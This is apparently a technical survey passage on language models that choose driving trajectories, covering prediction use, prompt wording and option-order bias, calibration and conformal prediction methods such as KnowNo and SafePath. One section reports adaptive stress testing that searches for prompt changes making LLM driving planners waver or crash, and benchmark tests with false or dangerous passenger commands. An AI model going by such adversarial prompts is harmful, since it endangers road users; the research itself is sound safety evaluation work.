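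Gangisetty and colleagues also added fog, rain or snow to clear scenes and found that the models changed their answers in 13.4% to 39.3% of cases. They treat the low rates as a sign that the models paid too little attention to the image. But the measure counts any change, right or wrong, and fog should not change the answer to every question. Their blank-image test is easier to interpret. Without a picture, the models often still gave confident driving advice, which can only have come from the question and what they learned in training. The study shows that these models can answer without using the scene, but it doesn't measure how often a selector would ignore a predicted path, because the models were never given a motion prediction or a list of candidate trajectories.

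All the models in these two studies are small by 2026 standards, and larger ones may do better.

### When the arithmetic is wrong

A model can use the prediction and still go wrong, because the usual format leaves the model to calculate the positions between start and end. In the format of *GPT-Driver*, with a destination three seconds ahead, the crossing cyclist is at (4, 20) and moving to (−2, 20). Under A, the ego vehicle moves from (0, 0) to (0, 30). The two are 20.4 m apart at the start and 10.2 m apart at the end, so comparing only those positions suggests plenty of room. To find the collision, the model has to work out where each of them will be at two seconds.

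For C, the model may make a different mistake by dividing the 60 m to the oncoming car by the ego vehicle's speed alone. That gives six seconds, but the actual time is three seconds because both cars are moving. A capable model can do either calculation if it writes out the steps, but it has no space for them when it must answer with a single letter, unless it reasons before answering.

*GPT-Driver* trained GPT-3.5 to list the important objects, and the half-second step at which each would enter the car's safety zone, before writing a trajectory. A program produced the training answers for this list by projecting the car forward at its current velocity and acceleration and checking for overlaps with the present and predicted positions of other objects. On the road, the model has to produce those times itself, and the experiments never checked whether they were right.

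The paper compares the language model's trajectories with those of UniAD, the planner that supplied the predictions. The language model's trajectories were closer to the human driver's on average (0.84 m against 1.03 m) but overlapped with other objects more often (0.44% against 0.31%). Poor use of the predictions could explain the extra overlaps, but so could the corrections that, according to the paper, other planners apply to their trajectories afterwards to avoid obstacles.

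### Giving the model the result

A program can calculate the risk of each candidate trajectory and write it beside that candidate, so the model only has to read it. For example, the program could write "A: hits the cyclist after 2.0 s if the cyclist crosses (60%); otherwise passes 2.0 m away".

The calculation must use the real sizes of the vehicles. If the cyclist rode at 1.5 m/s instead of 2 m/s, the formula for points would give a miss distance of 1 m for A, but a car 1.8 m wide would still hit a bicycle 1.8 m long crossing its path.

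The collision check also has to be frequent enough. The collision score in *GPT-Driver* tests for overlaps only at waypoints half a second apart. If the oncoming car started 55 m away, C would meet it head-on after 2.75 seconds. At 2.5 and 3 seconds, the centres of the two cars would be 5 m apart, so two cars 4.5 m long would not overlap at either check and C would pass.

A distance without context can mislead in the other direction. Trajectory A passes the oncoming car with 3.5 m between their centres. That is normal for cars in adjacent lanes but would be alarming if the car were a child running towards the road. The computed figures also depend on the accuracy of the motion prediction. If it assigns zero probability to the cyclist crossing, the program will report that A is safe, and the precise number may make the mistake more convincing.

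A program that finds a 60% chance of a collision can delete A without the model's help. Showing the model these figures is more useful when no fixed limit can decide between the candidates, for example when one passes a cyclist with little room and another brakes hard in front of a following van.

For a VLM, the program can draw the predictions instead. The sidewalk robot of Peng and colleagues already receives its candidate paths as numbered lines on the camera image, and the same image could include the cyclist's possible paths. The drawing also needs times, because the lines look the same whether the cyclist crosses A's path after two seconds or after four, well after the car has passed. Marking where the car and the cyclist would be at one, two and three seconds shows the difference. Drawing known predictions is much simpler than having a learned world model simulate the outcome of each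 candidate.

None of these experiments tests whether either remedy improves a selector's choices. *GPT-Driver* comes closest, but it used the computed times only as training answers and reported no version without them. A simple experiment could give one selector the same scenes and candidates with no predictions, with the most likely future, with every future and its probability, and with the computed risks. It would then count how often the selector picks a trajectory that collides in each case.

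## Asking the question: wording, order and the pull of the options

Two prompts can describe the same scene and list the same candidates, yet lead a model to different choices. If the navigation instruction changes from "go straight" to "turn right", a different trajectory may be correct. But the letter printed beside a trajectory and the order in which the prompt mentions two parked cars should make no difference. A passenger's request may reasonably affect speed or comfort, but not whether the car stops for a cyclist.

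### Wording, examples and driving style

Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, had four small open language models drive in Highway-env, the simple simulator that Cui and colleagues also used. At each step, the model read the position, speed, acceleration and lane of the surrounding cars, then chose to accelerate, decelerate, merge left, merge right or carry on. The options were manoeuvres rather than trajectories, but the prompt resembles a selector's.

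The prompt specified either a conservative or an aggressive driving style, with or without worked examples. Asking for an aggressive style made DeepSeek-R1 14B, Llama 3.2 3B and Dolphin 3.0 8B drive faster, but not Qwen3 8B. Qwen drove more aggressively when the prompt contained examples. Designers usually add examples to show a model what a good answer looks like, so they may not expect the examples to change how the car drives. Because the models responded differently, an engineer who replaces one with another has to retest the prompt.

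### Searching for prompts that cause trouble

Chakraborty and colleagues then searched for the changes that made the models least reliable. They allowed nine: asking for a conservative style, asking for an aggressive style, removing any of the four kinds of data about the cars, removing the examples, adding sensor noise, and shuffling the order of the scene details. At least one kind of data had to remain, which leaves 15 combinations. With two styles and the other three changes each on or off, one moment of driving gives $2 \times 15 \times 2^3 = 240$ prompts. Five answers to each prompt, over 20 moments, would make 24,000 answers.

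To reduce that number, the researchers used adaptive stress testing, in which a search program looks for the conditions that make a system fail. The program freezes the simulation at one moment, makes one change to the prompt and collects five answers from the model. It then scores the answers. One of the scores is their entropy,

$$H = -\sum_a \frac{C_a}{N} \log \frac{C_a}{N}$$

where $C_a$ is the number of times the model chose action $a$ in $N$ answers. The entropy is zero if all five answers agree and highest if all five differ. Another score uses the simulator's reward, so it finds prompts that lead to crashes even when the model answers consistently.

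The program adds further changes one at a time and records how much each one raises the score. Monte Carlo tree search then directs most later attempts towards combinations that have already raised the score, while still trying some others. This builds a tree in which each branch is a sequence of changes.

When this search was run in full on three of the models, Llama gave at least three different actions in five answers for about 60% of the altered prompts, Dolphin for about 52% and Qwen for about 24%. Searches limited to 60 of the 240 prompts found similar rates. At one safety-critical moment, Llama was about as likely to accelerate as to decelerate.

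These percentages don't isolate the effect of wording. Removing all positions from the prompt makes the question harder, and hesitation may then be reasonable. The models also sampled their answers with some randomness, so even an unchanged prompt would have produced some disagreement.

Stored trees could in principle warn of trouble during a drive. Chakraborty and colleagues matched each new scene to the most similar of 20 stored ones and predicted whether the model's choice would waver. The full trees reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.85 for Qwen but only 0.63 for Llama, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. One of the shorter searches scored 0.45 for Llama, slightly worse than guessing. Prompts from the trees also made Qwen crash in closed-loop drives, but the researchers found it hard to cause crashes consistently in new scenes.

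### What the passenger says

Bao, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Probing Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving Behavior*, tested three much larger models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. They wrote 1,500 variations of each of four everyday situations, changing the weather, traffic, vehicle type and how much of a hurry the passenger was in. They asked the models to choose an aggressive, neutral or conservative manoeuvre.

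Greater urgency for the passenger made the aggressive choice more likely when the car was merging onto a freeway, when another vehicle was merging and when the car was following a cyclist. In the freeway merge, the aggressive option was to accelerate and merge even if the traffic had to brake hard. An increase of one standard deviation in urgency raised the estimated probability of that option by about 19 percentage points. An urgent trip to hospital may justify a faster route, but the driver behind still needs the same distance to brake.

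Prompt language also affected the models' choices. When merging, they chose more aggressively in Chinese and French than in English, although the researchers had checked that the translations matched in meaning and tone. The results for yielding to a merging vehicle are harder to interpret, because the text describes Chinese prompts as more cautious than French ones but the coefficients in the table imply the opposite. The study is therefore better evidence that language affects the choice than of how the languages rank.

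GPT-4o was generally the most cautious of the three models, but when a pedestrian was near a crosswalk, all three almost always chose to slow down and keep moving while judging what the pedestrian would do. The options also included slowing sharply or stopping to let the pedestrian cross. Bao and colleagues interpret the models' choice as protective, but a selector that made this choice would keep rolling towards a pedestrian who was already walking to the crossing. The researchers used one fixed template for each language, and they note that different wording could change how often the models chose each option.

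Passengers can also say things that are wrong or dangerous. *Evaluation of Safety Cognition Capability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCD-Bench, a set of 5,043 questions about road images that covers such cases. Some commands refer to a car that isn't there, contradict themselves or ask for dangerous driving, and some statements describe the road falsely. GPT-4o rejected nearly all the false descriptions and openly illegal commands. But when a command referred to something missing or ambiguous, it asked for clarification only 42% of the time. Across these categories, the best open model gave safe answers to 54% of the questions, and three of the smallest did so for about 5% or fewer.

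The benchmark evaluates written answers from models that are now old, and its standard for a safe answer is sometimes too strict. For example, it treats "Change lanes to the right and accelerate" as a malicious command, although the manoeuvre may be safe on a clear road.

A similar problem arises if the prompt includes the passenger's own words. If the passenger in the cyclist example says that the cyclist is going to stop, and the model treats this as true, A looks safe. A simple precaution is to have another component convert requests into a few permitted settings, such as a destination or a preference for gentle braking, so that the selector never receives the passenger's claims about the road.

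### The order and letters of the options

A model may favour a particular letter or list position regardless of which trajectory is there. None of the driving studies described here measures how strong this bias is. Chakraborty and colleagues shuffle the scene details but not the options, and Bao and colleagues report no test of option order. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* puts its six trajectories in random order to reduce the bias.

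The sidewalk robot's VLM picked path 14 in two different scenes. The path may have looked best both times, or the model may have been biased towards the number. Renumbering the paths and asking the model again would help tell these explanations apart.

An engineer can test for the bias by shuffling the trajectories in every scene and counting how often the model picks each letter. Over 500 scenes with six options each, an unbiased model would pick each letter about 83 times, with a standard deviation of about 8. If it picked the first option 120 times, chance would be very unlikely to explain the result. Relabelling the options without moving them then shows whether the bias is towards the letter or the position.

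A model's bias toward the first option is easy to miss if the planner lists its candidates from best to worst, because the model then repeats the planner's choice. That choice is usually good on routine roads, so the model will seem to select well there. It will fail in the unusual scenes it was added to handle.

### Building a multiple-choice test from recorded drives

The options can also influence how a model reasons about the scene. *Deferred Exposure* studies this with AD-MCQ, a multiple-choice test built from recorded drives in Waymo's open dataset and an internal collection. The paper groups 489,042 five-second drives into 8,192 typical trajectories, each a list of ten positions half a second apart. In each scene, the correct answer is the typical trajectory closest to what the human driver did.

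Random wrong answers could be too easy to reject. The researchers therefore choose wrong answers, called distractors, that block some obvious shortcuts:

| Options in each test question | How the researchers choose them | What this makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 correct answer | Closest typical trajectory to the recorded drive | |
| 2 distractors | End about as far from the start as the correct answer, within 15%, but follow a different shape | Choosing by distance alone |
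| 1 distractor | Continues at the car's current velocity | Assuming that nothing needs to change |
| 2 distractors | Random picks from trajectories moderately similar to the correct answer | Rejecting options that are obviously out of place |

The distractors still differ clearly from the human's drive. In a typical question, the nearest distractor is about 7 m from that drive on average over the five seconds, while the correct answer is about 0.2 m from it.

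Of the 500 test scenes, 250 show the car braking or stopping on a straight course, 125 are left turns and 125 are right turns. The researchers left out slow driving and routine straight driving. In a typical test scene, a car that kept its current velocity would end up 27 m from where the human driver went. In one published example, a car approaches a stop sign at 8.9 m/s. At that speed it would travel 44 m in five seconds, but the correct option stops it after about 13 m.

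### Deciding before seeing the options

The study compared two ways of asking the question. In one, joint exposure, the model receives the camera images, the car's recent motion, the navigation instruction and all six trajectories in one prompt. It writes a plan and then selects the trajectory that fits the plan.

In deferred exposure, the order described earlier, the model chooses a speed and a direction before it sees the trajectories. The first prompt instructs the model to identify the evidence in the scene and work out what the car should do in response, and warns it not to treat the car's current motion as a reason to continue. The second prompt instructs it to pick the trajectory closest to its decision without revising that decision. Both versions had the same total text limit.

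| Method | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Joint exposure, no extra training | 28.1% | 34.0% |
| Deferred exposure, no extra training | 56.6% | 65.6% |
| Joint exposure, trained on correct choices | 61.1% | 72.3% |
| Deferred exposure, trained on correct choices | 76.4% | 79.0% |
| Deferred exposure, trained on choices and reasoning | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Random guessing would score 16.7%. Changing only when the options appeared raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points. The trained models learned from 5,000 other scenes by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The last row shows the full method, DEFT-RLVR, which also grades the reasoning behind correct answers against six to ten criteria specific to the scene. Another model writes these criteria without access to the recorded drive. Grading the reasoning added 1.5 percentage points for the larger model and 3.2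 for the smaller one.

The larger model scored higher still, at 84.1%, when trained to imitate a much bigger one. But that training lowered its average on 12 general visual tests from 54.8% to 51.8%, while DEFT-RLVR raised it to 56.1%. On 500 scenes from nuScenes, a dataset not used in the training, the untrained model with deferred exposure scored 39.6%. DEFT-RLVR raised this to 49.5% and imitation to 55.8%.

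The researchers attribute the benefit of deferral to anchoring, since a model that sees the trajectories early may pick one and build its reasons around it. The results are consistent with this, but deferral also makes the model finish its plan in a separate reply before it reads 60 pairs of coordinates, which could also help. A further comparison could use two replies with the options visible in both. If accuracy stayed high, the separate planning step would explain more of the gain than hiding the options does.

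The benefit of deferral also shrinks with training. When both versions were trained only on correct choices, deferral added 15.3 points for the larger model and 6.7 for the smaller one. Training may therefore partly reduce the influence of visible options on a model's choice.

Even with deferral, the other trajectories on the list affect the answer. A further experiment changed the distractors but kept the scenes and correct trajectories fixed. With two options, the untrained model scored 88.3% when the distractor had to be clearly different and 75.3% when it could be very similar. With ten options, these scores fell to 44.3% and 29.8%. Adding candidates can therefore improve the best trajectory on the list while making the model less likely to find it.

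### Wrong answers and wrong commitments

An answer counts as correct in AD-MCQ only if it matches the recorded drive. As with other open-loop scores, a safe trajectory can be penalised for differing from the human driver's. Here, stopping several metres early scores zero, the same as running a stop sign. An accuracy of 56.6% therefore doesn't mean the car would have crashed in the other 43.4% of scenes.

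Scoring against the recording can even reward a poor decision. Suppose that the cyclist in the running example stopped at the kerb and the human driver kept going. A would then count as correct and B as a mistake, even though A had a 60% chance of a collision when the driver had to decide.

Deferred exposure can also lock in a bad decision. A judging model compared each committed speed and direction with the recorded drive and rated them a match in 42.5% of scenes for the larger untrained model and 48.1% for the smaller one. With DEFT-RLVR, these figures rose to 50.1% and 58.2%. Human raters agreed with the judge on 92% of 200 sampled decisions.

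The final choices were correct more often than the commitments. With DEFT-RLVR, the larger model's final choice was correct in 77.9% of scenes and its commitment in 50.1%, so in at least 27.8% of scenes it chose the correct trajectory after a commitment the judge had marked wrong. Strict marking may explain some of these cases. A commitment to slow down is marked wrong on speed if the human stopped, even though the stopping trajectory may still be the closest option. In other cases, the model may have ignored its commitment, since only the prompt requires it to follow it.

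Deferring the options also defers any warnings written beside them. If a program labels a candidate "A: hits the cyclist after 2.0 s if the cyclist crosses", the model sees the warning only after it has decided what to do. A model that overlooked the cyclist and decided to keep its speed would then be instructed to choose A. The first prompt must therefore include the prediction about the cyclist, and a later check must be able to reject the choice.

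### How a known answer distorts an explanation

In a separate experiment, the same researchers tested what happens when a model sees the recorded drive before explaining what the car should do. They gave Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, two prompts for each of 100 difficult scenes. The prompts differed only in that one included the ten positions of the recorded drive, labelled as the true future.

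Two people rated the explanations without knowing which prompt had produced them. They found severe hallucinations in 29% of the explanations written without the recorded drive and 50% of those written with it. A severe hallucination was an invention that mattered to the decision, such as a mandatory-turn sign that didn't exist. In paired comparisons, the raters preferred the explanation written without the recorded drive 60.5% of the time and the other 24.0%, and the rest were ties.

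This is direct evidence that knowing the answer can make a model's explanation worse. It applies only indirectly to selectors, because the model saw one trajectory labelled as the truth instead of a list of candidates. It is more directly relevant to training data. The researchers report that developers commonly show the recorded drive to the model that writes example explanations, and a selector trained on those examples may learn to justify a choice instead of working one out.

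### Fixed templates, voting and deferral

The simplest remedy is a fixed template. Engineers can choose one language, one driving style and one rule for ordering the objects, such as most urgent first, then test that exact prompt and retest it after any change. This prevents accidental variation but doesn't remove bias, because a model that favours the first option will repeat the same mistake when the order is fixed.

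Shuffling the options and taking a vote deals with that problem more directly. Suppose a model picks the right trajectory from four options 60% of the time and otherwise picks whichever comes first. With one random order, it is right 70% of the time, because the right trajectory comes first in a quarter of cases. Now suppose the system asks four times, rotating the list so that each trajectory comes first once. If the four answers are independent, the right trajectory wins outright 93.6% of the time. The remaining 6.4% are four-way ties, which the system can treat as no usable answer. Voting over several wordings of the prompt works similarly.

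Voting fails when the model makes the same mistake regardless of order or wording. If it misreads the cyclist and picks the wrong option, A, 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, a majority of five independent answers will choose A 68% of the time, and asking more often would raise that figure. Qwen3.5-397B's single most likely answer was correct in 61% of the 100 AD-MCQ development scenes. When it answered each question 64 times, it produced the correct answer at least once in 88% of scenes, so no vote among those answers could have found it in the other 12%.

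Voting also takes time or computing power. At LanguageMPC's 2.5 seconds per answer, four calls in a row would take 10 seconds. Running them in parallel avoids most of that delay but needs about four times the computing power.

Deferred exposure has the strongest evidence of the three, although AD-MCQ is an open-loop test of two fairly small models. The test also allowed replies of up to 12,000 tokens (pieces of text), which would take two minutes to generate at 100 tokens per second. A car would need much shorter replies. For a real vehicle, whether the gains persist with shorter replies matters more than the accuracy measured without a time limit.

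Engineers can combine deferral with a vote by asking for several independent commitments and shuffling the trajectories for each one. A program could also do the matching. If the model commits to braking and staying in its lane, the program can find B from that trajectory's speed and position, without using the letters or list order. But "brake" can describe many trajectories, so the program would still need a rule for how hard to brake.

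## Reading the model's confidence and deciding when to defer

When a model picks trajectory A, the vehicle can drive A, query the model again, or defer to something else, such as a human driver. Designers usually base that decision on the model's confidence. They can read it from the probabilities the model gives to the option letters or prompt the model to write a confidence score. Both measures can be high even when the choice is wrong.

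### Letter probabilities and stated confidence

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it computes a score for every token it could write next. If $z_i$ is the score of option letter $i$, the probability of that letter among the options is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose that in the cyclist example the model gives A 0.55, B 0.30, C 0.10 and D 0.05.

A single letter's probability is easier to interpret than a written plan's. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, note that the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it depends heavily on length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a plan of ten tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of twenty tokens has 0.12, although the model was equally sure of each token. Their system, KnowNo, therefore labels each candidate plan with a letter and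 has the model answer with one letter.

If a company doesn't release its model's token probabilities, the prompt can ask for a confidence score instead. *PRIMA* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a driving system first published as CALMM-Drive, does this. In one of its examples, the closest of several pedestrians and cyclists is 4.49 m away. GPT-4o rates accelerating into the right lane at 0.9, moving right at a steady speed at 0.7, and slowing down in the lane at 0.35. In another example, a pedestrian is walking away from a car that is about to turn right, and the ratings are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4.

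The ratings in each set add up to about 2, so they can't be the probabilities that each action is the best one. They are also nearly the same in two quite different scenes. The model may write 0.9 for its first choice and 0.7 for its second whatever the scene, though two examples are weak evidence of this.

### Why a confident answer can be wrong

Letter probabilities add up to 1 whatever options are listed, so a high probability shows only that the model scored that option above the others, as in the forced choice between A and C.

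Confidence also can't reflect an object missing from the model's input. Yao and colleagues describe a simulated left turn in which a fast oncoming vehicle was 33.46 m away, just beyond the 30 m range their system used. The model was confident about accelerating through the turn. By the model's next decision, two seconds later, the car no longer had room to avoid the crash.

Bias toward certain option letters also distorts the probabilities. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5 in KnowNo, the model was biased toward options D and E and against A and B.

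Reasoning before answering can make the probability a model gives its answer misleading. PRIMA notes that a model's final answer depends largely on the text it has already written, so a small variation early in the reasoning can lead to a different choice. Suppose a model concludes in 60% of its attempts that the cyclist will stop and picks A, and concludes in the other 40% that the cyclist will cross and picks B. Once it has written its conclusion, it may give the matching letter a probability of 0.99. Each attempt then looks almost certain, even though the choices split 60–40 across attempts. An engineer who wants both the benefits of reasoning and a useful probability has to sample several lines of reasoning, which adds delay.

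Engineers can check how far to trust a model's confidence scores by testing whether they are calibrated. If a model gives 200 answers with a confidence of about 0.9 and 150 are right, a score of 0.9 means the model is right about 75% of the time. This correction applies only to similar scenes, and it doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that works even with badly calibrated confidence scores. Instead of correcting the scores, it uses them to choose a prediction set, a group of options that contains the right one with a stated probability. Ren and colleagues brought the method to language-model planning for robots, with these steps:

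1. Collect $N$ cases in which a person has labelled the right option, and choose an acceptable error rate $\varepsilon$.
2. Run the model on each case and record the score $s = 1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the right option. A high score means that the model nearly missed it.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$, counting from the smallest, as the threshold $\hat q$. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
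4. In a new case, keep every option with a probability of at least $1 - \hat q$.

With 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, the position is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.75, the method keeps options with a probability of at least 0.25:

| Candidate | Letter probability | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.45 | kept |
| B | 0.30 | 0.70 | kept |
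| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | removed |
| D | 0.05 | 0.95 | removed |

If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, the score of its right option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The right option therefore has at least a 90% chance of scoring no higher than the threshold, which is the 90th smallest old score, and so of staying in the set.

The guarantee holds even if the model is poor. A poor model gives low probabilities to the right options, which raises the threshold score, so the method keeps more options. A fixed cut-off, such as LUNA-AD's 0.1, has no such guarantee unless labelled cases support it.

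The simplest alternative to KnowNo adds up the options' probabilities, starting with the most probable, and keeps options until the total passes 90%. In the cyclist example it keeps A, B and C, because A and B total only 85%. This rule is sound if the letter probabilities are calibrated, but an engineer doesn't know whether they are.

The 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. An unlucky set of 99 cases gives a threshold that is too strict, and for about one set in a hundred the real rate would be below roughly 82%. Ren and colleagues correct for this by using 400 cases and calibrating for a lower error rate than the one they promise. The lower target loosens the threshold, so the method keeps more options, and the promised rate holds for 99% of the calibration sets they could have drawn.

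For driving, the number of cases is a bigger obstacle. The position in step 3 must not exceed $N$, which requires $N \ge 1/\varepsilon - 1$. A 10% error rate needs at least nine cases, a 1% rate needs 99, and a rate of one in a million needs 999,999. With fewer cases, the method can guarantee the error rate only by keeping every option. A 10% error rate would be intolerable on the road, because a car that makes a decision every two seconds makes 30 a minute, and on average three of the 30 sets of options would lack the right one.

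### What the robots needed from people

KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", to four plans written by the language model. If the prediction set contains only one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot asks a person to choose from the set. If the right option is missing from the set, the person stops the robot, and if the right option is the fifth one, the person supplies the action.

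The guarantee therefore covers the robot and its helper together. It assumes that the helper always answers correctly, the text describes the objects correctly, and the robot can carry out the plan. In the kitchen experiment, where a mobile robot handled objects on a counter, the plan was right in 87% of trials, but the robot completed 76% of the tasks.

| Experiment | Plans right without help | Plans right with KnowNo | How often the robot asked |
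|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen robot | 62% | 87% | 67% of trials |
| Sorting toy food, several steps | 41% | 76% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |

The simple adding-up rule needed more help to reach the same success rate, with the robot asking in 81% of kitchen trials and every sorting trial. With GPT-3.5 and its letter bias, planning in the kitchen task still succeeded 87% of the time, but the robot would have asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. The theory predicts this, since the method makes up for a weaker model by asking more often.

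At a help rate of 58%, a car deciding every two seconds would ask its human for help about every three and a half seconds. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros fine-tune robot planners to produce smaller prediction sets. They report smaller sets and fewer requests for help than with other fine-tuning methods. A smaller set is useful only if the promised rate still holds, so engineers must recalibrate after this training.

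The sorting task also needed a different calibration, because each step affects the next. If every decision has an independent 90% chance of being covered, ten in a row are all covered only 35% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole sequence as one case and score it by its worst step. The resulting threshold covers every step of a new sequence with the target probability, but the sets are usually larger. The guarantee applies to sequences in which earlier steps went correctly. A car would need calibration drives of comparable length, because the lowest probability in a drive tends to fall as the number of decisions grows.

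### SafePath: generate, filter, choose

SafePath, the system by Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea whose prompt appeared earlier, applies the same idea to driving. A language model first writes several candidate paths. A language model then answers a multiple-choice question about them, and conformal prediction removes the low-probability options. Finally, the system picks the remaining path with the lowest expected collision risk, or hands control to a human if the uncertainty is too high.

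In an open-loop test on recorded drives from nuScenes, the reported collision rate was 0.13% for SafePath with GPT-3.5 and 0.44% for GPT-Driver, a reduction of about 70%. GPT-Driver is not a demanding baseline, however, since UniAD already collided less often than it did.

In ten simulated sequences, SafePath had a success rate of 98%, compared with 73% for the baseline. These rates aren't multiples of 10%, so they must average over something finer than ten pass-or-fail results, such as steps or repeated runs. Ten sequences are still a small sample of traffic. Neither result separates the effect of the conformal filter from the effect of the collision-risk estimate in the last stage, which might have improved the choices without any filter.

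### A safe option in the set and an unsafe choice

Doula and colleagues state in the abstract of the second version of their paper (May 2025) that SafePath guarantees a safe trajectory with a probability that the user sets. The mathematics supports a weaker statement, that the prediction set contains at least one safe path with that probability. The vehicle drives one path from the set, and that path may be unsafe.

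In the cyclist example, the filter keeps A and B. This meets the guarantee because B is safe, but the guarantee doesn't cover the choice between them. If motion prediction gives the cyclist a 60% chance of crossing, the last stage estimates a collision risk of 60% for A and zero for B, and chooses B. If the predictor misses the crossing and expects the cyclist to stop, the estimated risk is zero for both, because A passes 2 m from a stationary cyclist and B stops well short. If the system then breaks the tie by using the letter probabilities or favoring progress, it drives A, with a real collision risk of 60%.

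For the driven path to be safe, three things must go right. The list must contain a safe path, the filter must keep one, and the last stage must pick it. The chance of an unsafe choice is at most the sum of the chances of failure at each stage:

$$P(\text{unsafe choice}) \le P(\text{none on list}) + P(\text{all removed}) + P(\text{wrong pick})$$

Conformal prediction limits only the filter's failure rate. If the list fails 5% of the time, the filter 10% and the final pick 10% (invented figures), the bound on the overall failure rate is 25%, and the user's 10% setting controls less than half of it. An engineer could measure the actual overall rate by counting how often the driven path is unsafe, rather than how often the filtered set contains a safe one.

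Acting only when the set has a single option would avoid a final pick among several, but it would not guarantee an error rate of 10% or less for those decisions. Suppose that 80% of sets have several options and always contain the right one, while 20% have one option. The right option is then in 90% of sets overall even if half of the single options are wrong. KnowNo's kitchen results could hide a similar problem. The robot acted alone in 33% of trials and the plan was wrong in 13% of trials, so up to 39% of its unaided choices could have been wrong. The true share may be much lower, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that.

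### What SafePath takes for granted

Calibration needs a label for the right answer, and SafePath treats the recorded human path as safe. Most human driving is safe, but a recording shows only one outcome, and as with AD-MCQ, it can make A look right because the cyclist happened to stop. Calibrating on such cases trains the filter to keep risky paths that turned out well. Near-misses are rare in ordinary recordings but concentrated in the kind of scene designers want a language model for.

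The test of the guarantee also helped the system, because Doula and colleagues added the recorded path to the candidates before measuring how often the set contained a safe path. This is a fair way to test the filter alone, since the filter can't keep a safe path that isn't among the candidates. But a vehicle on the road has no recording of the next few seconds, so all its candidates come from the language model. If those candidates include a safe path in 95% of scenes and the filter keeps one in 90% of those, the set contains a safe path in 85.5% of scenes. A path driven by a human may also stand out among paths written by a model, which would make it easier for the filter to keep than a safe path the model wrote.

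SafePath compares paths by the similarity of their text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. Embeddings suit sentences better than coordinates. "(3.5, 20)" and "(-3.5, 20)" differ by a single character, but they put the car on opposite sides of its starting lane. Two descriptions of almost the same path can also differ in most of their digits. The distance in metres between the paths at each moment would be a more direct measure, and it takes very little computation.

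The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old cases and the new one would not change their joint probability. Successive moments of one drive violate this assumption because they resemble each other far more than they resemble moments from the next drive. As a result, 99 calibration cases from five drives carry much less information than cases from 99 separate drives would. Calibrating in dry daylight and then driving in rain also violates the assumption. Replacing the language model, rewording the prompt or changing how the planner generates candidates does too, so engineers have to calibrate again after any of these changes.

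*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* uses adaptive conformal inference, a method designed for changing conditions, to estimate the uncertainty of pedestrian predictions for a mobile robot. The method widens its margins after a prediction fails and narrows them while predictions hold. This works because the robot soon observes where each pedestrian went. A selector gets no such feedback, because no one labels afterwards which of the car's four candidate trajectories was right.

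Even when exchangeability holds, the promised rate is an average over all scenes. Suppose the prediction set contains the right option in 94% of routine scenes, which make up 95% of the total, but in only 14% of the remaining scenes, which are dangerous. The overall rate is still 90%. *Context-Aware Conformal Prediction for VLM-Based Driving Scene QA* reports that ordinary conformal prediction can fall far short on rare perception questions and high-risk driving scenes, and its method uses features from a driving planner to account for context. Calibrating separately for scenes with cyclists near the road is simpler, but it requires enough labelled examples, and dangerous scenes are the hardest to collect.

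### Stated confidence in PRIMA

PRIMA offers no guarantee and uses confidence differently. Every two seconds, GPT-4o receives an overhead drawing and a text description, names its three best manoeuvres and rates each between 0 and 1. For each manoeuvre, a planner generates 128 trajectories and keeps the best. The system then drives the trajectory with the highest

$$S = c \cdot J_f^{0.3} \cdot J_g$$

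where $c$ is the stated confidence, $J_f$ measures how well the trajectory follows the manoeuvre and $J_g$ measures its general quality. $J_g$ is zero if the planner foresees a serious violation, such as a collision that would be the car's fault or leaving the road, and then no amount of confidence can save the trajectory.

Without such a violation, a trajectory with higher confidence can beat one with a higher quality score. If two trajectories follow their manoeuvres equally well and the model's confidence is 0.9 in one and 0.4 in the other, the second needs a quality score more than 2.25 times as high to win. As in SafePath, the protection depends on the prediction being right. If the predictor misses the crossing cyclist, A's quality score isn't zero, and high confidence in A makes the system more likely to choose it.

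Yao and colleagues used nuPlan's random test set, with simulated drivers who react to the car, to test what the ratings add. With the confidence term, 95.8% of runs avoided the severe failures that reduce the score to zero, up from 93.1% without it. Driving by stated confidence alone scored 82.84 out of 100, compared with 84.97 for general quality alone and 87.11 for the full formula.

In a second experiment, Yao and colleagues took 50 starting situations in which the model, with a confidence of at least 0.8, overruled a trajectory with a better planning score. They ran each situation twice, following the model's preference for the first two seconds in one run and the planning score in the other, with the same planner afterwards. Following the model succeeded in 45 situations and following the planning score in 42. The two runs ended differently in only three situations, and the model's choice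 succeeded in all three. If neither choice were better, the same one would still succeed in all three a quarter of the time. Yao and colleagues call the result directional evidence, which seems right.

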